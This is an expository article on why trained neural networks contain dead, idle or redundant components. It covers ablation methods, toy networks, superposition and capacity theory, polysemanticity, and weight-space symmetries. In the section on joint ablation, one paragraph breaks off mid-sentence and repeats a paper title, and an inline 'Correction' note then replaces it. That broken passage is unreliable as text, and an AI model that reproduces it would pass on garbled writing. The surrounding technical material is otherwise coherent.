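# Why trained neural networks contain inactive or redundant components: modularity, superposition and redundancy

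## What counts as inactive or redundant, and the rival explanations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function gives good outputs on example data. Nobody assigns a role to any particular part, and some parts of the trained network seem to have none. Some neurons output zero on every input tried. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, can often be removed with hardly any loss in performance. Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT in 2019 and found that most contributed very little.

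Engineers make networks smaller and faster by pruning parts whose removal does no harm. It is harder to learn how a network works from these removals, because a part may be useless, it may have a duplicate, or the test may not have used it. Researchers use "inactive", "dead", "redundant" and "prunable" rather loosely for these situations, although each word fits a different measurement.

### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

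A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The simplest such function in common use is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and exactly zero otherwise. The neuron's output on a given input is called its activation. A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same input, and their outputs are the input to the next layer.

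Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, a, and the output of a multilayer perceptron or MLP, m, which is a small network of ordinary neurons. After L layers the stream is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out in a form equivalent to this:

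h = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step inside each layer. Removing a component deletes one term from the sum. Later terms may then change too, because each block computes its term from the total so far. This causes much of the trouble with removal experiments.

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes attention weights over the tokens available to it. These weights sum to 1, so they cannot all be zero. The head outputs the weighted average of "value" vectors computed from those tokens, so it can still output almost nothing if nearly all of its weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero. In many trained models, the first token of the text has such a value vector. A token that receives much of a head's attention while carrying little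 information is called an attention sink.

A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can record or remove as a unit, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or an expert. An expert is one of several alternative MLP blocks in models that select which of these blocks to use for each token.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output with some other value, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and measures the change in behaviour. Experimenters differ over what to put in. If a(x) is the component's output on input x, the usual choices are these:

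- Zero ablation puts in 0.
- Mean ablation puts in the average of a over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation puts in the value from a matched input that differs only in the detail under study. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of "The managers" in place of "The manager", where the behaviour of interest is the choice between "is" and "are".
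- Optimal ablation puts in whichever constant gives the lowest average loss. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed it.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, even though setting its output to zero seems the natural way to remove it. Suppose a head adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream on every input. The later layers were trained with that vector present, so zeroing the head's output can put them in a state that never occurred in training. For this reason, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats zero ablation as more aggressive than mean ablation.

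Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a network's performance. Deletion is the loss of the information that the output carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the new value itself, which may lead later layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or may be inconsistent with the information from other components. Only deletion is relevant to whether the network needs the component, and the choice of replacement value can change the measured damage several-fold.

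In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put ablation methods on a single scale. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers and assign +1 to a component's natural value, −1 to its value on the partner prompt and 0 to the midpoint. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt, so two experiments that are both described as removing a component may have disturbed it by quite different amounts.

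### Four findings that are easy to run together

A component is inactive if its output is zero or near zero on the inputs at hand, though it may be active on others. A dead neuron is one that gives no output on any input tested. The two are hard to tell apart by observation because every test is finite. A neuron that responds to one input in ten thousand has about a 90% chance of not responding to any input in a random sample of a thousand.

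There is also no agreed measure of inactivity for attention heads. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve measures in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, some based on attention weights and others on the size of the value vectors or of the head's output. They set the thresholds so that each measure flagged about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Even for the two measures that agreed most, only 58% of the heads flagged by either were flagged by both.

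A component can also be active while nothing downstream uses its output. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) shows this by construction. It starts with a small network whose last hidden layer has activity u and whose output is θu, then adds units with unrelated activity v and outgoing weights of zero. The output is now θu + 0·v, which still equals θu. A recording would show the added units responding to inputs, but removing them would not change the network's output on any task.

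A component is redundant, in the broad sense, if other components also supply its information or function. Casper and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a unit is redundant if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units. Removing a redundant component can still change the network's output, as another of their constructions shows. Suppose two units both have activity 1 and their outgoing weights are 10.5 and −9.5, so the output is 1. The units carry the same information, but setting the first to zero changes the output to −9.5, and setting the second to zero changes it to 10.5. A smaller network could do the same job with one unit, but only if the remaining weight were changed to 1.

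Finally, a component is prunable relative to a particular test if removing it changes the result little. Whether it qualifies depends on the measure used. Casper and colleagues count how many inputs keep the same label after the removal. This is stricter than comparing accuracy, because a damaged network can make different mistakes and still have the same accuracy. They also distinguish individual from joint prunability, since ten units may each be removable alone but not all together.

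### Five explanations

The first possible explanation is that inactive or redundant components are left over from training, which starts from random weights, usually in a network with far more units than the task requires. As Casper and colleagues summarise it, Frankle and Carbin's 2019 "lottery ticket" hypothesis holds that the crucial computation in some networks happens in a sparse subnetwork whose initial weights happened to suit the task. The rest of the network would consist of losing tickets, though Casper and colleagues note that this leaves open why they do no harm. Degeneracy, meaning that many settings of the weights compute the same function or reach the same loss, helps explain why leftovers remain. If training optimises only the loss, it does not favour a setting without spare parts over others with the same loss.

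Duplication means that two or more components of the finished network supply the same thing, so any one of them is enough. The copies could have arisen by accident or because spare capacity made the network more robust during training.

According to the idle-module explanation, some components seem inactive only because the test does not use them. A module is a group of components that work together on one kind of task and matter little for others, so a test of arithmetic would leave modules for French grammar idle. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe work in which Guo and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the model Llama-2-7B. The effect of zeroing a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from the code-hosting site GitHub, and zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia text left the loss there unchanged. This is good evidence that a head's use can depend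 on the input, but it does not establish that the head belongs to a module, which would require evidence of several components in use together.

The fourth explanation, superposition, is that every component matters, but only a little for any one thing. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations (a pattern across many neurons). In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This would necessarily make neurons polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. Researchers often look for the separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

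Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Entanglement is the broader term for separate functions being mixed in the same components or weights, whether or not the network is short of capacity.

The last explanation, compensation, concerns the experiment as well as the network. In self-repair, a behaviour partly survives ablation because the contributions of other components change. A backup head, for instance, matters little in the intact network but much more once another head is removed. Ahmad and colleagues dispute the term's suggestion of a spare that switches on. They argue that the compensating parts oppose the main component all along, in fixed proportion to its signal, and that ablation simply ends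 that opposition. Under both accounts, the measured damage should understate what the removed component contributed.

These explanations can overlap. "Leftover" describes how a component came to be there, and duplication describes what it does now, so a duplicate can also be a leftover. A backup that computes the same function as the component it replaces is also a kind of duplicate. A neuron may function mainly as part of a module that is idle during the test and still contribute slightly to the task being tested. Different components in one network can also have different explanations, which is probably normal.

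The explanations conflict when they are applied to a single component on a stated set of inputs. A unit that is inactive on all of those inputs cannot be supplying a duplicate signal there. If removing a unit seriously harms performance on one kind of task and has no effect on the others, it is wrong to describe the unit as contributing a little to every task.

### Five tiny networks

Simple arithmetic shows which experiments can distinguish the explanations. In each network below, the correct output on task A is y = 1, and removing unit u has little or no effect on the network's output for that task. Removing a unit means setting it to zero.

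(a) Dead unit. y = u + v, where u is 0 on every input and v = 1.

(b) Duplicates. y = min(1, u + v), with u = v = 1 on both tasks.

(c) An idle unit contributes nothing on one task but may be needed on another. Suppose a network's output is y = u + v, where u and v are the contributions of two units. On task A, u = 0 and v = 1, so the first unit is idle. On task B, u = 1 and v = 0, so the first unit supplies the whole output.

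(d) In the thin-share case, there are 100 outputs, and each of 100 units supplies 0.01 of every output. Task A reads one output and task B reads another. Unit v is any unit other than u.

(e) In the backup case, v = ReLU(1 − u) and y = u + v, with u = 1 on both tasks. In the intact network, v = 0. If u is set to 0, v becomes 1, so y stays at 1.

| Network | Recording on task A | Remove u, task A | Remove u and v, task A | Remove u, task B |
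|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Dead unit | u silent, and silent on B too | y stays 1 | y falls to 0, as it does without v alone | no change |
| (b) Duplicates | u and v both active | y stays 1; v stays at 1 | y falls to 0, though removing v alone does nothing | no change |
| (c) Idle unit | u silent, but active on B | y stays 1 | y falls to 0, as it does without v alone | y falls from 1 to 0 |
| (d) Thin share | u and v both active | y falls to 0.99 | y falls to 0.98 | y falls to 0.99 |
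| (e) Backup | u active, v silent | y stays 1; v rises from 0 to 1 | y falls to 0, though removing v alone does nothing | no change |

The dead unit and the idle unit give identical results in every experiment on task A, so telling them apart requires testing other inputs.

Removing both units together identifies the duplicates and the backup. The loss from removing both, minus the losses from removing each alone, is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the duplicates and for the backup, and zero in the other three networks. The duplicates are an example of what philosophers of causation call overdetermination, in which each of several causes would have been enough on its own. Mueller argues that methods that change one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

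To tell the duplicates from the backup, one has to record v as well as remove u, because the duplicate is active throughout and the backup becomes active only once u is removed. Tested alone on task A, the backup looks like a dead unit, since its output is 0 and removing it has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that scores taken one unit at a time in the intact network may fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. It instead ranks candidates by how much their ablation effect grows once the main components are removed. For v in network (e), the effect grows from 0 to 1.

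In network (e), v rises in a straight line as u falls, reaching 0.5 when u is set to 0.5. It is therefore not a switch, which would stay at 0 until u fell below some threshold. Removing u entirely cannot distinguish the two, so the test must include intermediate values of u.

The thin share is easy to overlook because a loss of 0.01 disappears in rounding. Summed over all 100 outputs, it comes to 1, which equals the loss from removing the idle unit on task B. The thin share also goes unnoticed if the experimenter scores the task as passed whenever y is above 0.5. Removing 49 units then causes no failures, but removing the fiftieth makes the whole task fail. Units whose contributions simply add up can therefore look like mutual backups on a pass-or-fail score, so joint removal is a clean test only if the experimenter measures the output itself.

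Results from real networks can be ambiguous in just this way. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), a study of small *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026)

[Correction: the paragraph just above breaks off by mistake and should be deleted. The text below replaces it.]

Results from real networks can be ambiguous in this way. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that, in transformers trained on a sorting task, removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1% on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8%. The paper interprets this as evidence of a redundant circuit whose components compensate for one another. But its fourteenfold ratio is the joint loss divided by the average single loss, and a group of fourteen components whose small effects simply add up would give about the same figure. The result therefore supports redundancy only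 if the group has clearly fewer than fourteen components.

The replacement value matters even in networks this small. If tasks A and B are equally common, the idle unit's mean is 0.5, and mean ablation on task A moves y from 1 to 1.5. The unit did nothing on that task, so the damage comes entirely from inserting the mean, which is called spoofing. If the duplicates are at 1 on every input, their mean is also 1, and mean ablation of both changes nothing.

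The table does not show how each unit came to be the way it is. The dead unit may never have worked, or it may have worked early in training and then stopped. The duplicates may have arisen by accident or because training favoured them. Researchers have to follow a network through training, or change how they train it, to decide between these explanations.

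## Superposition: a mathematical account of shared components

In the thin-share network of the previous section, every unit supplied a hundredth of every output. Superposition offers a reason training might produce such an arrangement. Overlapping directions let a network represent extra features with little interference, as long as few features are active at once. Most of the theory goes back to very small networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

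### The toy model

The input x is a list of n artificial features. Each feature is active with probability p. When active it takes a value spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. The network squeezes the n features into a hidden vector h of only m numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the hidden space. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, so the estimate of feature i is ReLU(Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ). The term with j = i is the signal. The other terms are interference, which vanishes only if the other directions are perpendicular to wᵢ, and m dimensions have room for only m perpendicular directions. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

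L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues first trained networks with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. For comparison, they also trained a linear version without the ReLU. It gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and did not represent the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. The ReLU network did the same when the features were always active, but it represented more than five as they became sparser. The less important features began to share dimensions first, at the start in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the same way.

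The ReLU lets a network benefit from superposition because it sets negative numbers to zero. If two features point in opposite directions and only one is active, the readout for the other is negative, and the ReLU changes it to zero, the correct value. A slightly negative bias b also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the outputs for active features. In a linear network, which has no ReLU, the interference from representing extra features always increases the loss at least as much as representing them reduces it.

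### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features, one hidden dimension and zero bias. The mean square of a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/3.

One option is to drop the second feature, with W = [1, 0]. The network then recovers the first feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the second. The expected loss is p/3.

The other option is to store the two features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These are exact when at most one feature is active. If both are active, which happens with probability p², the larger comes out too low by the value of the smaller, and the smaller comes out as zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. The mean square of that value is 1/6, so the expected loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

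At p = 0.05, dropping a feature adds 0.0167 to the loss, while sharing adds 0.00083, one-twentieth as much. At p = 1, the two options add the same amount.

Fixing the bias at zero makes sharing look somewhat better than it otherwise would. With a bias, the network could output the dropped feature's average, p/2, which reduces the loss from dropping it to p/3 − p²/4. Storing the features in opposite directions without a bias then gives a lower loss only if p is below 4/7. The better choice also depends on importance. With zero bias, if the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, dropping the second gives a loss of Ip/3 and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. At p = 0.05, sharing is better only if I exceeds about 0.026, so it is still best to drop a sufficiently unimportant feature. Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance over a grid, training ten networks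 at each point, and found sharp boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, sharing a dimension and giving it a dimension to itself.

Whether a feature can be recovered depends on the readout. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same example with features that are either on or off. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, but the share explained by the ReLU readout approaches 100% as they become rarer. A linear readout fitted to a layer may therefore miss a feature that later layers can use.

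The number of features that can be active together is also limited. Three directions at 120° to one another fit in a plane, but they sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active has the same representation as an input with none. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) bounds how many of n on-off features can be active in m dimensions if ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is to identify them correctly. If the directions are spread evenly enough, it succeeds on nearly all random inputs with up to roughly m/log n active features. A guarantee for every possible input covers only about √m active features, even with ideally spaced directions. These theorems concern well-chosen matrices and do not show that training finds them.

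### Feature capacity and the loss of one neuron

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature takes up in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each of three directions at 120° has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than m, so once they reach that total, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

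In the best allocation of the available capacity, a little extra capacity would lower the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would still lower the loss at a rate above λ when the feature already has nearly all of one. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would lower the loss at a rate below λ.

To find when features share dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues solve a model in which a few squaring neurons approximate a weighted sum of many squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ². Sharing depends on the features' kurtosis k, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. If k is 3 or less (a normal distribution has k = 3), the most important features each get a whole dimension and the rest get none. If k is above 3, features with importance between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ share dimensions.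 For example, if each feature is nonzero 5% of the time, and then takes one of two opposite values, k is 20 and features with importance between about 0.1λ and λ share dimensions.

A layer should therefore contain a mixture of dedicated and shared dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports such a mixture in an experiment with five hidden neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. At activation rates between about 0.2 and 0.5, three neurons represented one feature each, and the other two together represented three more. At a rate of 0.12, only one neuron represented a single feature, and the other four together represented six.

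Capacity describes the geometry of the directions, but the effect of an ablation also depends on how those directions line up with the neurons. Suppose every wⱼ has length 1, and let wⱼₖ be its entry for neuron k. If only feature j is active and there is no bias, setting neuron k to zero multiplies the readout of feature j by 1 − wⱼₖ². A direction that spreads evenly over 100 neurons has wⱼₖ² = 0.01, so feature j loses 1% of its signal. Zeroing the neuron also adds interference of at most 1% to the readouts of the other features.

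The loss from removing one neuron is much larger when added over all features than it is for any single feature. The squared entries of each feature's direction sum to 1, so with n features and m neurons, this total loss averages n/m per neuron. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, the average neuron carries ten features' worth of signal. A neuron in a layer that uses superposition can therefore look dispensable when tested on any single feature and still carry more signal in total than a neuron dedicated to one feature.

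The damage can also be confined to a few features. If two features point in opposite directions along a single neuron, removing that neuron destroys both and leaves all the others intact. Scherlis and colleagues show that when a layer uses all its capacity, the features fall into blocks and interfere only within their own block. In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues similarly prove that full use of capacity in the ReLU toy model confines each feature to one of several mutually perpendicular subspaces, so changing a feature disturbs only the features in its own subspace. These subspaces need not line up with particular neurons, so removing a neuron may still affect several subspaces.

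### Computing with shared neurons

The toy model only stores features and reads them back. Neurons in a real network also compute new features, which is harder. Elhage and colleagues gave a first example by training a small network to output the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons. Without sharing neurons, the network would use two per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values.

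The standard test case since then has been the universal AND problem. A layer receives n on-off values, few of them on at once, and must make it possible to read off "A and B" for every pair. Using one neuron per pair would be wasteful, since a thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that a network can use the same weights for unrelated calculations if the inputs are sparse enough.

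Hänni and colleagues construct such a layer in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are on. The readout for "A and B" averages all the neurons connected to both A and B. Other active inputs also make some of these neurons fire, but sparsity makes this uncommon and averaging reduces its effect.

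For a fixed number of active inputs and a tolerated error ε, the layer needs on the order of (log n)⁸/ε² neurons, or about √n/ε² times logarithmic factors if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These rates hold for very large n and are not practical estimates. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

In this construction, redundancy and superposition occur together. If 200 neurons are connected to both A and B, losing one of them lowers the readout of "A and B" by about half a percent, so each neuron is nearly redundant for that pair. But each neuron also contributes to the readout of every other pair of its inputs, so it can overlap heavily with other neurons on any one output without being a copy of any of them.

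Adler and Shavit (2024) prove the first lower bounds for computation in superposition in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider one architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of N ANDs, given suitable weights. There are N! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least about N log₂ N bits. A fixed number of m × m layers, with a fixed number of bits per weight, holds on the order of m² bits. The width m must therefore be at least of order √(N log N), and their construction needs a width of order √N · log N.

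Storing the N answers takes only about log N dimensions. For a million ANDs, ignoring constant factors, these formulas give about 20 dimensions for storage, at least 4,500 neurons for computation and 20,000 neurons for the construction. Hänni and colleagues need fewer neurons because their layer computes a fixed list of all the pairs, whereas Adler and Shavit require the architecture to handle any list in any order.

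These constructions show what suitable weights could do, but the evidence that training finds such weights is mixed. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 ReLU neurons that Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 to output the ReLU of each of 100 features. It did better than a network that computes the ReLU of 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which Braun and colleagues took as a sign that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the training target included an unintended linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed it.

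Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the clean task. With the usual squared error, it handled only half the features. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network learned a shared code, with 5 to 7 neurons per feature and 10 to 12 features per neuron. Sharing in this task evidently depended on the loss function as well as on a shortage of neurons.

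### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers usually infer superposition from polysemantic neurons, which are very common. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to explain about 307,000 GPT-2 neurons with short descriptions written by GPT-4. The descriptions captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. But polysemantic neurons can arise in several ways, most of which can occur even when the network has enough dimensions for all its features.

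Rotation is the simplest way for neurons to become polysemantic. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, whose directions w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (0.71, −0.71) lie at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and each has capacity 1.

Ablation does not show whether features are in superposition or only distributed across neurons. Setting one of the two neurons to zero halves the readout of both features. In a layer of 100 neurons with 100 perpendicular feature directions spread evenly across them, removing any one neuron reduces every feature's readout by 1%, exactly as in the layer with 1,000 features. Small losses across many features therefore point to distributed directions, but superposition is only one possible cause of such directions. Demonstrating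 superposition requires showing that the layer has more recoverable features than dimensions.

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues explain how neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, an effect they call incidental polysemanticity. Random initial weights sometimes tie two features to the same neuron. Training with a regularisation penalty that favours sparse activity, or with noise in the neurons, can then strengthen the overlap. They support this explanation with mathematics and experiments.

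Another hypothesis about noise, listed in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), is that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, encourages redundant representations and so polysemantic neurons. In an informal note, *Superposition Without Compression*, Butterworth (2025) argues from a toy example that mixed solutions outnumber tidy ones among the settings with low loss. A commenter objected that the note treats superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing, and its argument does apply only to polysemanticity.

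In other cases the problem is the experimenter's list of features. A network can multiply x by y by subtracting the square of x − y from the square of x + y and dividing the result by four. Its neurons will seem to mix two unrelated inputs, although x + y and x − y are the natural quantities for this calculation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the further concern that, in language models, inputs from apparently unrelated concepts may share a word form. A neuron that responds to river banks and to savings banks may be detecting the word "bank".

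According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each of these causes. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence that a network is short of capacity.

### Scarce capacity beside unused neurons

Scaling laws, the regular way in which a model's loss falls as the model grows, provide some independent evidence for a shortage. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) connects these laws to interference between features. Randomly chosen directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If a network represents all its features in overlapping directions, and interference dominates its error, doubling the width should halve that error. The paper's toy model behaved this way for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the model represented only the most common features, without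 interference, the rate of improvement depended on how quickly the frequencies fell off.

In open language models, the width-dependent part of the loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. Shi and colleagues caution that the analysis treats each token as a feature and examines only the final layer, which turns activations into word predictions. It therefore does not establish that the intermediate layers are crowded.

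A larger model can have more layers as well as wider ones. The number of weights in a transformer grows roughly as depth times width squared, so at a fixed size a wider model must be shallower. Sun, Yang and colleagues trained language models of 152 shapes, with 0.3 million to 50 million parameters, for *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026). The best depth rose roughly as the 0.46 power of the parameter count, which implies that the best width rose only as about the 0.27 power. Beyond some point, then, extra layers were a better use of parameters than extra width.

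Recordings of real networks show that some neurons never respond, which is hard to explain if capacity is so scarce that features must share neurons. Scherlis and colleagues assume that extra capacity never raises the loss, and under that assumption the best solution uses all the available capacity. A layer at its optimum should therefore not have an empty dimension while useful features still interfere with one another.

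One possible explanation for unused neurons is that capacity is scarce in some layers and plentiful in others, since each layer has its own limit. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers held many features in superposition, while middle layers included neurons dedicated to single high-level features. If this explanation is right, unused neurons should be concentrated in layers where features rarely share neurons. Finding many of them among heavily shared neurons would count against it.

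Training may also fail to reach the optimum. Suppose the two features now have two dimensions available, but lie in opposite directions along the first and leave the second empty. Moving one feature to the empty dimension would cut the loss from p²/3 to zero, a reduction of only 0.00083 at p = 0.05 and about 0.00000033 at p = 0.001. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues more generally that when features are sparse, the pressure to separate them is so weak that regularisation or random noise in training may overwhelm it.

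Chance can produce both shared and unused neurons in the same network. If each of 1,000 features were assigned independently and at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about 37% of the neurons would have no feature, 37% would have one and 26% would have two or more. Real training does not assign features this way, but the accidents of initialization that Lecomte and colleagues describe tend to produce a similar result. If this explanation is right, different random starting weights should leave different neurons unused, and making use of the unused neurons should lower the loss.

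The neuron may also be the wrong unit for counting capacity. Features occupy directions, and a layer can have an unused direction even though every neuron responds to something. Adler and Shavit's bound on computation comes from the number of bits in the weights, so a network could be short of weights in one place and have idle neurons in another. In transformers, the tightest limit may be the residual stream, which usually has several times fewer dimensions than an MLP has neurons, and a spare neuron would not relieve a shortage of dimensions there.

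A seemingly unused neuron might also detect something very rare. That would explain why it seems unused, but it would fit the theory of superposition badly. In one toy network, Elhage and colleagues placed five features in a plane and made one of them rarer. The others moved closer to it, and when it became rare enough, the network stopped representing it. Rare features should therefore share dimensions or disappear, and neurons shared by many features should fire more often than most neurons. If 100 independent features, each active on one input in 10,000, drive the same neuron, it will respond to about 1% of inputs.

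## Why training can leave duplicate or useless units: the mathematics

A network can leave some neurons unused while others each represent several features, without raising the training loss. For example, there are infinitely many ways to set the weights of a network with eleven neurons so that it computes exactly the same function as one with ten.

### Placing a small network inside a wider one

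Take a network with one hidden layer and one output:

y = a₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here σ is the non-linear function, wᵢ and bᵢ are the incoming weights and bias of unit i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight, and a₀ is the output bias. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, describe three ways to add a unit without changing y:

- Split an existing unit in two. Both halves keep the old w and b, and their outgoing weights satisfy a₁ + a₂ = a.
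- Set the new unit's outgoing weight to zero. Its incoming weights can then take any values.
- Set the new unit's incoming weights to zero. It then outputs the constant σ(b) on every input, and a change in a₀ cancels its effect.

Sussmann is credited with proving that, in a network with one hidden layer of tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) and no duplicate or useless units, reordering units and flipping signs are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function the network computes. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) extends the splitting construction, which replaces one unit with copies that divide its outgoing weights between them, to deep networks.

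The three constructions leave different numbers of parameters free. With ten inputs, an extra unit adds twelve parameters: ten input weights, a bias and an outgoing weight. Setting the outgoing weight to zero leaves the other eleven free. A constant unit leaves two free, its bias and its outgoing weight, as long as a₀ offsets its output. A split leaves one free, the division of a between a₁ and a₂.

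### Redundant units that cannot simply be deleted

If a unit has split evenly into two copies, so that a₁ = a₂ = a/2, deleting one copy halves the original unit's contribution to the output. Each copy is therefore redundant but not prunable, like the paired units in Casper and colleagues' example.

| Extra unit | Activity | Effect of zeroing it | Harmless way to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even copy | matches its twin exactly | the shared contribution halves | delete it and double the twin's outgoing weight |
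| Zero outgoing weight | can vary in any way | none | delete it |
| Zero incoming weights | constant | the output shifts by a constant | delete it and adjust the output bias |

A search for correlated activity finds the copy but can miss the unit with no outgoing weight, because that unit's activity may not resemble any other activity in the layer. Ablation finds that unit but makes the copy look useful. The constant unit looks useful under zero ablation but useless under mean ablation.

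Removing both units together can also mislead. In the duplicate network of the first section, either copy was enough because the output was capped. There is no cap here, so if the shared activity is 1, removing one copy lowers the output by a/2 and removing both lowers it by a. The effects add up, as they do for thin shares. If the experimenter measures squared error instead, and the output was correct to begin with, removing one copy raises the error by a²/4 and removing both raises it by a². The joint increase is twice the sum of the single increases, which could be mistaken for compensation. Comparing the two activities directly, and then merging the units, avoids both mistakes.

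### Whether training stays at a copy

That such settings exist does not mean that training ends at one. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. If δ(x) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on input x, the slopes for unit i are

∂L/∂aᵢ = Σₓ δ(x) σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

∂L/∂wᵢ = aᵢ Σₓ δ(x) σ′(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) x

The slope for bᵢ is the second formula without the final x. The small network stops learning when all its slopes are zero. If a unit is then split, both copies have the same two sums as the original, so every slope is still zero however a is divided. Two copies with equal outgoing weights also receive identical updates, so plain gradient descent can never separate them.

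A disconnected unit is usually less stable. Its incoming weights have zero slope because its outgoing weight, aᵢ, is zero. But aᵢ itself has a nonzero slope unless the unit's activity is unrelated to the remaining error, so gradient descent generally reconnects the unit.

A point with zero slopes may be a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss, or a saddle, where some small changes do. For networks with one output, Fukumizu and Amari prove that either kind can occur, depending on the curvature of the loss. In one simulation, they generated data, with a little noise, from a function that two hidden units can represent exactly. They found the best network with one hidden unit and split that unit evenly into two copies. All one million nearby settings they tried had a higher error, so they concluded that the copies sat at a local minimum. A network stuck there would contain duplicates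 even though the task needs two different units.

Another simulation began with a network of three hidden units close to a local minimum of this kind. The error barely changed for about 50,000 passes through the data, then fell steeply as the weights moved away. A network could therefore contain duplicates simply because training stopped too early.

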